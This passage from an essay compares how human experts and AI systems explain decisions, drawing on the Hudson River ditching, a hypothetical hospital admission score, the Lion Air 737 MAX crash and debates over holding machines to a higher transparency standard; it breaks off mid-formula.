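# Explaining machine decisions and human expert decisions in aviation and medicine

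## What counts as explaining a decision

To explain a decision is to say why it came out as it did. Pilots and doctors routinely explain their decisions to colleagues, to patients, and to inquiries when something goes wrong. Computer programs now take part in the same decisions, and users, regulators and lawmakers want reasons for what the programs do. Researchers disagree about whether machines should meet the same standard of explanation as human experts, or a stricter one, or whether a good record in testing makes explanation largely unnecessary. They disagree partly because "explanation" covers several things, and people who ask "why?" often want different ones.

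A patient may want an explanation they can understand and act on. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of one author's father, who saw his oncologist after a cancer diagnosis. The oncologist explained the state of the disease, went through the treatment options and answered his questions. The father came away feeling that he was a partner and had some control, and he trusted the treatment. The report doesn't describe how the oncologist had privately weighed the options.

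The cockpit case is US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 that hit a flock of birds shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009. Both engines lost almost all thrust. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a second-by-second account of the crew's actions. The captain first told the controller that he was turning back to LaGuardia. About half a minute later the controller offered him a runway there, and he answered, "we're unable. we may end up in the Hudson". He asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, then turned that down too. The cockpit recording stops about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, with the aeroplane just above the river. All 155 people aboard survived.

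While US Airways Flight 1549 was in the air, the captain's "unable" was enough to explain why he was heading for the river, because the controller only needed to know which runways to stop offering. The first officer was just as brief about restarting the engines. The checklist called for 300 knots, and he said "we don't have that"; the aeroplane never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike.

The investigators had more than a year to examine causes and alternatives. The NTSB attributed the loss of thrust and the ditching to large birds in both engines. It also examined whether the captain could have returned to LaGuardia. *NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia* (CBS News, 2010) reports that, in simulator work, the plane would have just reached the runway if he had turned back immediately. *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* (HeraldNet, 2010) adds that he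 would have had to decide with little or no time to assess the situation.

A certifying authority has to ask a different question, and ask it before any accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a type of aeroplane for all the flights its crews will make, so one captain's reasons on one flight are of little use to it. The NTSB criticised the FAA for approving the aeroplane's ditching certification without determining whether pilots could achieve the required descent and speed with no engine thrust. For AI in aviation, the European agency EASA likewise wants the level of explanation to fit the operational context.

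### An admission score

To distinguish these requests, suppose an emergency department uses a score to decide whom to admit. Low blood oxygen adds 2 points, age over 65 adds 1, and confusion adds 1. The department admits anyone who scores 3 or more.

That rule is the *global explanation*, an account of how a decision-maker decides across all the cases it meets. Three yes-or-no findings give only eight combinations, so anyone can check them all. The department admits patients with low oxygen who are also over 65, confused, or both, and sends everyone else home. An 80-year-old who is confused but has normal oxygen scores 2 and goes home, which might alarm a doctor. The case of an admitted patient would not reveal this.

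A 72-year-old woman with low oxygen and no confusion scores 3. A *local explanation* is an account of why one particular decision came out as it did, and hers is "low oxygen and age". A counterfactual explanation is a local explanation that describes what would have changed the result. With normal oxygen, she would have scored 1 and gone home. At 60, she would have scored 2 and also gone home. Phillips and colleagues note that a decision often has several widely differing counterfactuals, of which a system may show only one. The choice matters because treatment may raise her oxygen but can't change her age.

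None of this shows that admitting her was a good idea. For that she needs a *justification*, which gives reasons why a decision was right or permissible, whether or not those reasons caused it. Figures on how often similar patients get worse at home would serve as one, even though the score doesn't include them. The NTSB gave this kind of justification for flight 1549 when it concluded that ditching "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". This judgement of the decision would hold even if the captain had chosen the river for a poor reason.

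An explanation can also describe a model accurately without justifying a decision based on its output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a model trained to predict death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. "Low risk, because of asthma" would have been a correct description of the model but a bad reason to give someone less care.

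### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the 72-year-old read on the screen that the hospital was admitting her because she lives alone. She might find that convincing, but it would be false, since the score has no entry for living alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a *plausible explanation*, which sounds right to its audience, from a *faithful explanation*, which correctly describes the process that produced the decision. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome. The judge cannot detect the fault by reading carefully, because someone who understood the model well enough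 to check the explanation would not need it.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with the tool because highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust the wrong answers, but the highlights would not show how the model worked.

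They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will be inaccurate somewhere, and they ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both definitions and the graded view, and adds the condition that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the idea of plausibility to the stories people tell afterwards to justify what they did.

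### Interpretable and opaque models

The admission score is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can read its rule and apply it by hand. Lipton's test is whether someone can take the inputs and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses nearly the same test. A model's size matters at least as much as its type. Lipton points out that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The admission score would therefore stop passing the test at some point if it grew from three items to three hundred.

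If the hospital replaced the score with a large neural network, it would have an *opaque model*, one whose rule nobody can work out by inspecting it. Publishing the network's internal numbers would not change that. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also uses "black box" for formulas that a company keeps secret, but secrecy is a different problem, which publication may solve.

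The hospital would need a *post-hoc explanation* to get reasons for the network's decisions. The decision-maker or a separate tool produces this kind of explanation after the decision. One common method is to build a second, simpler model that copies the network's outputs. The copy might agree with the network on nine patients in ten. Rudin argues that some disagreement is unavoidable, because a completely faithful copy would make the network unnecessary. A copy can also match the network's outputs but compute them differently. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and doesn't explicitly use race. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so a copy could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which would give a defendant a false explanation of how the model made its prediction.

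### The same decision by impression

Without the score, a doctor might look at the same woman, form an impression and admit her. The table shows what the doctor could put in each slot.

| | The score | A doctor deciding by impression |
|---|---|---|
| Global explanation | The points and the threshold | No written rule. She may offer a maxim, such as "I keep in anyone who looks likely to get worse" |
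| Local explanation | "Low oxygen and age", straight from the sum | "Her oxygen was low and she looked exhausted", in answer to a question afterwards |
| Counterfactual explanation | Enter normal oxygen: 1 point, home | "With normal oxygen I'd have sent her home", a claim about herself that nobody can rerun |
| Justification | What happens to patients who score 3 | What happens to the patients she admits, and the medical knowledge she can cite |

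The doctor's first three answers are post-hoc and may or may not be faithful. Lipton thinks people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since for all anyone knows, we may decide by one process and explain by another. Phillips and colleagues go further and judge people's explanations of their own decisions largely unreliable. Their claim is about how good such explanations are as evidence, and this doctor may still be exactly right about the oxygen.

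The doctor also has some advantages over the score. She can consider something that none of the three items covers, and the patient can ask her further questions. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no AI system that could explain itself in a two-way exchange. Chatbots now routinely hold such exchanges, but a fluent explanation may still misdescribe how the chatbot reached its answer. The doctor and the score are easiest to compare in the justification row, because a hospital can count outcomes for both in the same way.

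### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues also propose four principles for AI systems that have to be explainable. *Explanation* requires the system to supply evidence or reasons for its output or its process, as when the screen shows "3 points" with the items underneath. This sets no standard of quality, so even a wrong reason would satisfy it. *Meaningful* requires that the intended audience understand the explanation, so a nurse might see the points while the patient hears that her oxygen is low and that at her age the staff want to watch it. *Explanation accuracy* requires the explanation to reflect correctly how the system reached its output, so the screen must list only the items the program added up. This is close to faithfulness and separate from whether the decision was correct. *Knowledge limits* requires the system to operate only in the conditions its designers intended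 and only with sufficient confidence, so the program returns no score for a child of six or when the oxygen probe has slipped off.

Making an explanation accurate can conflict with making it meaningful. In the NIST report's example, a neuroscience professor gives colleagues the technical detail of a new finding but gives friends a much simpler version. An explanation of a decision based on three items has little to leave out, while an explanation of a large neural network's decision has to leave out nearly everything.

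Omaar and Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, disagreed with the emphasis in NIST's draft. They commented that decision accuracy does more for users' trust than explanation accuracy does, and that NIST should add decision accuracy to the properties that characterise trust.

### Dennett's three stances

The NIST principles deliberately allow many kinds of explanation, which can be sorted by a much older distinction. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting the moves of a chess computer.

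Taking the physical stance means reasoning from the object's actual state and the laws of nature: the admissions computer is blank because water got into it. Taking the design stance means relying on what the parts are for and assuming that they work: the program adds the points and compares the total with 3. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as rational and crediting it with information and goals: the doctor believes the patient will get worse at home and wants to prevent it. An account from the intentional stance is an *intentional explanation*, and an account of how the parts work together is a *design-level explanation*.

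Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. The same person can consistently take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. He also thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance, so opponents had to ask what the most rational move would be. Predictions from the design stance can fail if the computer breaks down, and those from the intentional stance can fail if its design is flawed. On his account, whether the computer "really" has beliefs makes no difference to how an opponent predicts its moves.

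Others want a stricter rule for when to explain behaviour by beliefs and aims. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours, but "it wants food" does. By that test, an intentional explanation is well justified for the doctor but poorly justified for the admission score, because one piece of arithmetic covers everything the score does. It is less clear whether the test justifies one for a large neural network.

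The stances matter to the comparison between people and machines because people usually want different kinds of explanation from each. They ordinarily accept an intentional explanation from a doctor or a pilot without asking how the brain produced the decision, while critics of opaque models often want a design-level explanation of the machine. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a *double standard*, in which machines are held to a higher standard of transparency than people who make the same decisions. They think explanations of algorithmic decisions should also be intentional. Someone who sides with Rudin can reply that an interpretable model provides a faithful design-level explanation, and that it would be odd to settle for less because doctors can't provide one.

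People disagree about which kind of explanation a decision-maker owes, and whether the answer should change when the decision-maker is a machine. They also disagree about whether the explanation has to be faithful, or whether a sound justification is enough even if it played no part in the decision, and about how much anyone needs beyond the single case. A patient may be content with a local explanation, while an authority that must approve thousands of future decisions has reason to want a global one, or else a great deal of testing. Some would drop the demand for explanation altogether if the testing were good enough. More evidence won't resolve the part of this disagreement that is about values, but much of it depends on facts, such as how faithful experts' and machines' explanations are in practice, and whether people who receive them make better decisions.

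## The case for one standard for people and machines

If a doctor and a computer program can make the same decision, it seems fair to ask both for the same sort of explanation. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan defend that view in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. Their quarrel is with people who think the explanation should expose the program's inner workings, when nobody expects a judge's reasons to expose the workings of the judge's brain. In steps, the argument runs:

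1. The reasons people give for a decision don't reveal the process that produced it.
2. We accept such reasons anyway, from judges, doctors and officials.
3. Engineers can get machines to supply reasons of the same kind.
4. No other difference between machines and people justifies asking machines for more.
5. So anyone who accepts a person's reasons but insists on seeing a machine's inner workings is applying a double standard.

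In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument for one standard to two premises and opposes it. Günther and Kasirzadeh dispute its conclusion in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describing two kinds of situation in which they would hold machines to a higher standard.

Step 1 mixes two claims. The first is that the reasons people give leave out the mechanism behind their decisions. A doctor who says she admitted a patient because of low oxygen tells us nothing about her neurons, and hardly anyone would dispute this claim. The second is that people are often wrong about why they made a decision. Zerilli and colleagues hold both, and most of their examples are meant to support the second. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed loan applicant than a dishevelled one. They cite a review of research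 on courts, which concluded that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways. They add that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to support it. The loan example is only one person's opinion, and the publicity finding shows that judges can be biased, not that they misreport their reasons. Psychologists' experiments on self-report test the second claim more directly.

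The evidence for step 2 comes mostly from law. Trial judges have wide discretion, appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's honesty, and the losing side often needs permission to appeal. Young (2022), reporting on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, adds that recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision either. Bonezzi's team thinks people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

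For step 3, Zerilli and colleagues borrow a list of four styles of explanation, illustrated with car insurance. A company could tell a driver how much each factor counted for or against her, tell her what share of drivers like her got the cheapest rate, or describe a similar past customer. It could also tell her what would have to change, for instance that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if 10% or less of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues think the weighted factors and the "what would have to change" answers are closest to ordinary human reasons, and they compare the weighted factors to a judge's remarks when passing sentence. A separate program can produce both kinds of explanation by querying the model, without examining its internal workings. These explanations have the same form as human reasons, but they may be false. Rudin's warning about copies of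 a model applies here, since an approximate copy can name a factor that the model never used.

Step 4 needs the most defending. One program may decide for millions of people, far more than most officials do. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a national supreme court also binds a whole country, and that wide reach just means high stakes, which call for closer scrutiny whoever is deciding. People, unlike programs, can also lose their jobs or go to prison over their mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. That reply seems hasty, because the company selling the program does have motives, and it may also supply the explanations.

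The remaining difference is that committees and appeals catch some individual bias. Proponents of a single standard respond by citing a 1978 experiment in which people at a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in if the person added "because I have to make copies", which is no real reason. Groups may therefore insist on a justification and still accept a poor one.

### Why they prefer reasons to inner workings

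Zerilli and colleagues think that intentional explanations, which cite beliefs, aims and reasons, are the right kind for practical decisions, and that design-level explanations usually aren't. They reject the view that human reasons are second best, accepted because brain science isn't good enough yet.

In their example, Mary stays home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving to buy a home. Someone who hears this understands her choice and could argue with it. A complete account of her brain states that evening would be far longer and would help nobody, including Mary. Ordinary explanations also address a contrast (why she stayed in rather than going out), pick out the few factors that mattered, and form part of a conversation. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, speakers should say only what is necessary and relevant. A design-level explanation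 is likely to break both rules, so in their view extra detail can make a decision less transparent to the person it affects.

They say the same of official decisions. A judge writes for the people in the case, who want to know why they lost and whether to appeal. On this view, a patient whom a program turns down for an operation needs that kind of explanation, and a diagram of the network would be useless to her.

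A list of weighted factors may not be an intentional explanation, since it mentions no belief or aim. Zerilli and colleagues concede that for computers the items will normally be elements of a high-level programming language rather than beliefs and desires. But whether the explanation counts as intentional matters less than who it is for, and they accept that an explanation can suit one audience and be totally inadequate for another. Their case is strong for the patient or the defendant, but it gives no reason to withhold a design-level explanation from an engineer who has to repair the machine or an official who has to approve it.

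### The House of Lords and the government's reply

Their main example of a double standard comes from the UK Parliament. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". The committee accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until there was a solution. It also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to require more transparent forms of AI, even if these were somewhat less powerful and accurate.

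Zerilli and colleagues fear that hospitals and courts would then choose worse systems because they are easier to inspect, and that deep learning would not be used in the fields that could gain the most from it. Doctors and judges would meanwhile go on making the decisions, though they can't meet the standard either. How much a hospital would lose by waiting depends on how much better the opaque system is at the particular task, and Zerilli and colleagues give no figures for any medical task.

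The UK's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) raises the same worry about patients. Ministers wrote that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI and so deny patients an important part of their care. The health department pointed out that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnostics, would rely on deep learning. It preferred to work around the problem with counterfactuals and explanations of how much weight each input carried, the two styles that Zerilli and colleagues favour.

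The committee was closer to its critics than this suggests. It thought full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems and was often unhelpful, and that explainability would usually be more useful to the public. How much the committee was asking for therefore depends largely on what "full and satisfactory" means. If a good judge's written reasons would meet that standard, the committee was asking of machines roughly what we ask of people. But it also said that deep networks could not yet provide "thorough" explanations, so it probably wanted more than a few weighted factors. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a later briefing, omits the adjectives and reports the recommendation as a rule that such a system must be able to produce an explanation of its decisions, which is a much easier test to pass.

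### The legal version

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) reach a similar position from American law. Their Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists began with what the law requires of people. They found that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Answering these questions doesn't require knowing how bits flow through a computer or signals through neurons.

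Explanations take time, so people don't demand them for everything. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think we generally demand one when the decision affected somebody else, finding a mistake could lead to something useful, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. A surgeon who put off an important operation because of the phase of the moon would owe an explanation because the decision meets all three conditions.

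The law's requirements then vary a great deal. A judge passing a criminal sentence must give reasons, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the injury whatever its reasons were. This is a problem for anyone who wants machines to meet "the human standard", because there are several, and a program that replaced a juror would have to explain much less than one that replaced a judge.

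Doshi-Velez and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a machine's reasons are true, which Zerilli and colleagues don't. Suppose the hospital's neural network admits the 72-year-old woman with low oxygen, and a separate explaining program offers the rule "admit if blood oxygen is below 92%". The rule is faithful around her case if it gives the same decision as the network for her and for patients who differ from her only slightly. A tester can check this without examining the network's inner workings, by entering the same patient with oxygen at 94%. The rule would now send her home, so if the network still admits her, the explanation is wrong. The rule only has to hold for similar cases, so it needn't fit a young cancer patient. A regulator could require faithful explanations for a set share of decisions and let the rest be more complex.

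They expected practical obstacles. A doctor who gave no reasons at the time can usually supply some later if the patient sues, but a program can't unless its designers arranged to store the data. Designers also have to build in the terms people will ask about, such as sepsis, and a lawsuit may involve a term nobody thought of. In 2017 they also wrote that AI systems couldn't refine an explanation afterwards without more training data. Chatbots can now do this, at least in form.

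On balance, they recommended holding AI to a similar standard to people "for the present", and said that society might want a different one later. This would stop companies and officials from using a machine to avoid responsibility, without placing demands on developers that no person faces. They admitted that there was little data on what explanations would cost, so their recommendation was provisional and based more on costs than on a principle of fairness.

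### Pilots and surgeons

Much of the evidence that people are opaque concerns judges, lenders and jurors, whose mistakes are hard to see. No measurement shows what sentence a judge should have given, and an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it. Licensed pilots and surgeons work with physical things, and their bad decisions often become apparent within minutes or days. The general evidence that Zerilli and colleagues cite, such as the finding that people can't handle more than three or four relationships at once, presumably covers pilots and surgeons too, but the evidence about grooming and newspaper coverage doesn't obviously apply to them.

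Pilots' reasons are also easier to check. Data from flight 1549 confirm the first officer's remark that the aeroplane was too slow for the restart checklist. A surgeon who stopped an operation because the patient's blood pressure collapsed can point to the monitor. Because such records show that the stated fact was true but not that the person acted on it, they weaken the claim that human reasons are unreliable without refuting it.

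The bigger change is to step 2, the claim that we accept people's reasons. Written reasons are a large part of what the loser of a court case can use to judge the decision. Airline passengers get no reasons from the captain and board anyway, because they trust the licence, the training and the airline's record. A controller who accepts a one-word answer such as "unable" is likewise relying on a good deal of earlier checking of the pilot. A program that gives equally brief reasons isn't comparable to the pilot unless somebody has checked it as thoroughly.

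Zerilli and colleagues' scheme allows for this. They separate checks on whether a decision-maker has the right qualifications from checks on how well it performs, and they want both for sensitive work such as medical screening, whether a person or a machine does it. Their position is therefore more demanding than the slogan "no double standards" suggests. It also affects their answer about scale. A pilot flies one aeroplane at a time, while the same software might fly a whole fleet, and no pilot's decisions affect as many people as a supreme court's. If scrutiny should rise with the stakes, a rule that treats pilots and software alike would subject the software to more scrutiny than any individual pilot.

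Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that newly graduated doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues and experienced doctors don't, because the risk of error has fallen and the doctor's time has become more valuable. By that reasoning, a newly installed diagnostic program should also have to explain its decisions at first. It might have to do so for longer than a new doctor, since its explanations take no time away from patients.

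The assumption that people store the information they need to explain a decision later is reasonable for a diagnosis, especially since many medical providers require notes. It is less reliable when a captain has half a minute to choose between landing on a runway and landing in a river. In that case, a machine that logs every input could leave a better record than the captain.

The argument from practical reason also applies differently in the two professions. Before an operation, a patient has to decide whether to consent, and she needs a few relevant reasons and some idea of what would change the advice. That is the sort of explanation Zerilli and colleagues have in mind, and it is hard to say why a program should have to give her more. After a crash, investigators want to prevent another, so they explain a failed engine by its parts. An automatic landing system takes over a pilot's decisions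 but is also a piece of the aeroplane. Asking for its inner workings looks like a double standard if we compare it with a pilot, but not if we compare it with other equipment, which we already explain that way.

### Lower the demand on machines, or raise it on people

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that we demand different explanations from machines and people. We could make the demands equal by asking less of machines or more of people, and supporters of a single standard don't always say which they mean.

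No surgeon could give a design-level account of her own judgement, even if her hospital insisted, so the only way to apply one standard to inner workings is to stop demanding such accounts from machines too, as Zerilli and colleagues propose. Hospitals can raise other standards for people by requiring fuller notes, second opinions or regular reviews of results. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues want independent reviews and published reasons, whether a person or a machine decides.

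Requiring people to explain more of their decisions has drawbacks. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Having to explain a decision can also change it, for better or worse. The law doesn't require juries to explain their verdicts, partly for fear that they would then choose whatever was popular.

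Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, had the same doubt about people but reached a different conclusion. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he told an audience in Sydney in 2017 that "when you ask a human you’re not really getting at the decision process". He said people decide first and then generate an explanation that may not be the true one. This was a passing remark about other people's research, so it adds no new evidence. Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, was amazed by the article but found this part of it reasonable. Norvig thought machine learning might come to work the same way, with one system trained to answer and another to explain the answer.

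He wanted checks on outputs alongside such explanations. If a lender tells him he lacked collateral, he said, that may be the real reason, or the lender may have disliked his skin colour, and he can't tell which from the explanation. This holds whether the lender is a person or a machine. Looking at many decisions together can reveal the bias. Applying these checks to both people and machines would demand more of each. But the checks would still not be enough for an individual case because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues say, figures on overall performance can't show who was to blame for a particular decision.

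Zerilli and colleagues allowed one exception to their own rule. They thought stricter standards for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. They doubted that transparency could supply a similar reason, because they knew of nobody writing on explainable AI who had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had come close two years earlier. They noted that designers can make a program store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and that anyone can then rerun the decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a surgeon's decision. If we can easily get explanations from machines that we can't get from people, the limits on what people can explain are a weak reason not to ask for more from machines.

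## The case for a higher standard for machines

Engineers can inspect a program and change it if they dislike what they find, which they can't do with a surgeon's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this justifies holding machines to a higher standard. Their argument starts from the premise that transparency is desirable in itself when it requires little sacrifice, which their opponents, Zerilli and colleagues, accept in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. If engineers can make a program more transparent than a person without unreasonable sacrifice, they have a default reason to do so.

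The transparency in question is at the design level, and Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people can be explained at that level too. They give the example of someone with coprolalia, a symptom of some neurological disorders that makes a person shout obscenities involuntarily. An observer could say that she wants to insult people, and might even predict her behaviour that way, but most of us would cite the disorder. So we do explain people by their workings when something has gone wrong, as we do with a broken machine. With people we usually can't get far, because neuroscientists don't yet know how the brain's wiring produces beliefs and intentions, and nobody can easily rewire a brain.

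Builders choose a program's design, so they are more responsible for what it does than anyone is for what another adult does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that builders owe a higher standard by default. Other considerations can override this default, for instance if the higher standard would keep a powerful opaque model out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

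Günther and Kasirzadeh use the example of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed soon after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018 (they date it to 2017), killing all 189 people aboard. Software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor sent it a wrong reading. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the aeroplane was going up and "decided" to correct it. Günther and Kasirzadeh object that this explanation omits the crucial fact that the designers let the software act on a single sensor. Many designs could have produced the same false "belief", and only someone who knew the actual design could see how to prevent a repeat.

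*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by KNKT, the Indonesian body that investigates transport accidents, gives the official account. The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was new on the MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they would probably make the aeroplane handle worse with its nose high. It added MCAS partly so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors and pilots could switch to it without simulator training. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. If the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

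The aeroplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The day before the accident, an engineer in Bali replaced the left sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT thinks a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the replacement. The engineer said it had passed its installation test, but later trials showed that the test should have revealed the error.

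The crew of the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, were the first to experience the fault. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned the captain that the aeroplane was diving. After 12 MCAS activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds, the crew switched off the electric stabiliser trim. This stopped the dives, and they flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain then reported a warning light and incorrect speed and altitude readings, but did not mention the stick shaker or that the crew had switched off the electric trim. KNKT attributes this to his incomplete understanding of how the failures and their effects were related.

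The next morning, another crew flew the same aeroplane. The stick shaker started as they took off, and several alerts appeared. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used electric trim to bring it back up, but this reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. He kept correcting it for several minutes while the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and read it out. Then the captain handed over control without saying how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. He couldn't keep the aeroplane from descending.

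Neither crew's manuals or training mentioned MCAS. In 2016 Boeing had proposed leaving it out, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that pilots wouldn't expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures would deal with a failure. Some of what the pilots did know was wrong for this aeroplane. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the MAX so that it didn't while MCAS was acting. Boeing had also intended every MAX to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the alert worked only on aeroplanes with an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't chosen.

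### Inspection or disclosure

MCAS was conventional software, and its makers could explain in a few sentences when it acted and on what input, so a rule requiring an interpretable model would not have kept it off the aeroplane. The case therefore does not directly support Rudin's argument for choosing interpretable models over opaque ones.

The MCAS case shows that being able to inspect a system is little use if nobody inspects the right parts. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" one, so it didn't have to do the formal analyses that could have exposed the reliance on one sensor. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. In the simulator, its staff tested an unwanted stabiliser movement of up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, at which two uncorrected activations could take the stabiliser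 to its full nose-down position. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the wider range but didn't update the stabiliser safety document. KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

The case for telling the crews is stronger. KNKT believes that pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of coping with it. They needed an explanation such as "If one sensor reads too high, the software will push the nose down, and it will do so again after you correct it. Switching off the electric trim stops it." This is a global, design-level explanation for the aeroplane's ordinary users, not for engineers after a crash. Zerilli and colleagues can allow for this, since they accept that audiences differ, but it counts against their general preference for intentional explanations. An intentional explanation might have helped too, though, because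 "The software thinks we're about to stall" would at least have pointed the crew towards the sensor.

It is hard to know how much disclosure would have helped. The earlier crew survived without having heard of MCAS. They had an extra pilot, and an engineer had told the captain about the aeroplane's recent problems, which KNKT thinks helped him identify the fault. After the accident, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin stressing the procedure for an uncommanded nose-down trim, but in March 2019 another MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, after a false angle-of-attack reading. Better information for pilots probably could not have made up for the design. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the final report lists nine contributing factors, so the accident is unlikely to have only one lesson.

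The aftermath fits Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument best. Boeing announced that it had redesigned how the sensors work with MCAS. About 250 MAX aircraft were in service at the time of the accident, and one software change could correct them all, whereas no airline can correct all its pilots' judgement with a single change.

But airlines also shape their pilots, by choosing and training them. Lion Air's records showed that the first officer had previously struggled with handling the aeroplane and identifying the right checklist, and that the airline's extra briefings hadn't fixed these problems. Lion Air bears some responsibility for that, but nobody expects it to give a design-level account of his brain. Control over a decision-maker makes someone responsible for the results. That alone does not show that they must also explain the decision-maker's inner workings, because a builder might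 instead meet the responsibility by testing the system thoroughly.

The other difficulty, which Young quotes from Bonezzi's team, is that a higher standard may be impractical and "perhaps detrimental to social welfare" when applied to algorithms that are opaque but more accurate than people. Young accepts this but insists that someone must first show that the algorithm is more accurate. Günther and Kasirzadeh could agree with both points, since their standard is only a default. The dispute is then about how accurate an algorithm must be to override the default, and their argument doesn't include a figure.

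They also mention in a footnote, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency, and that machines may have no such right. Suppose a scanner could show everything that went through a surgeon's mind during an operation. She could reasonably refuse to wear it, and a hospital would need a very good reason to insist. Privacy would therefore justify asking for less transparency from people even if neuroscience could make their thinking as easy to inspect as a machine's. This protection has limits at work. Pilots fly with a voice recorder running, and KNKT used one to reconstruct what the Lion Air crew said to each other. Companies also like to keep their designs confidential, but their commercial interest is a much weaker claim when lives depend on the design.

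### Networks whose reasons nobody can read

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that the explanation Zerilli and colleagues prefer may not exist for some machines. They imagine a network that picks out photographs with dogs in them. Its inputs are 1,200 numbers, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each giving the colour of a pixel. The network combines them into further quantities, and one that helps decide the answer might be:

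x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

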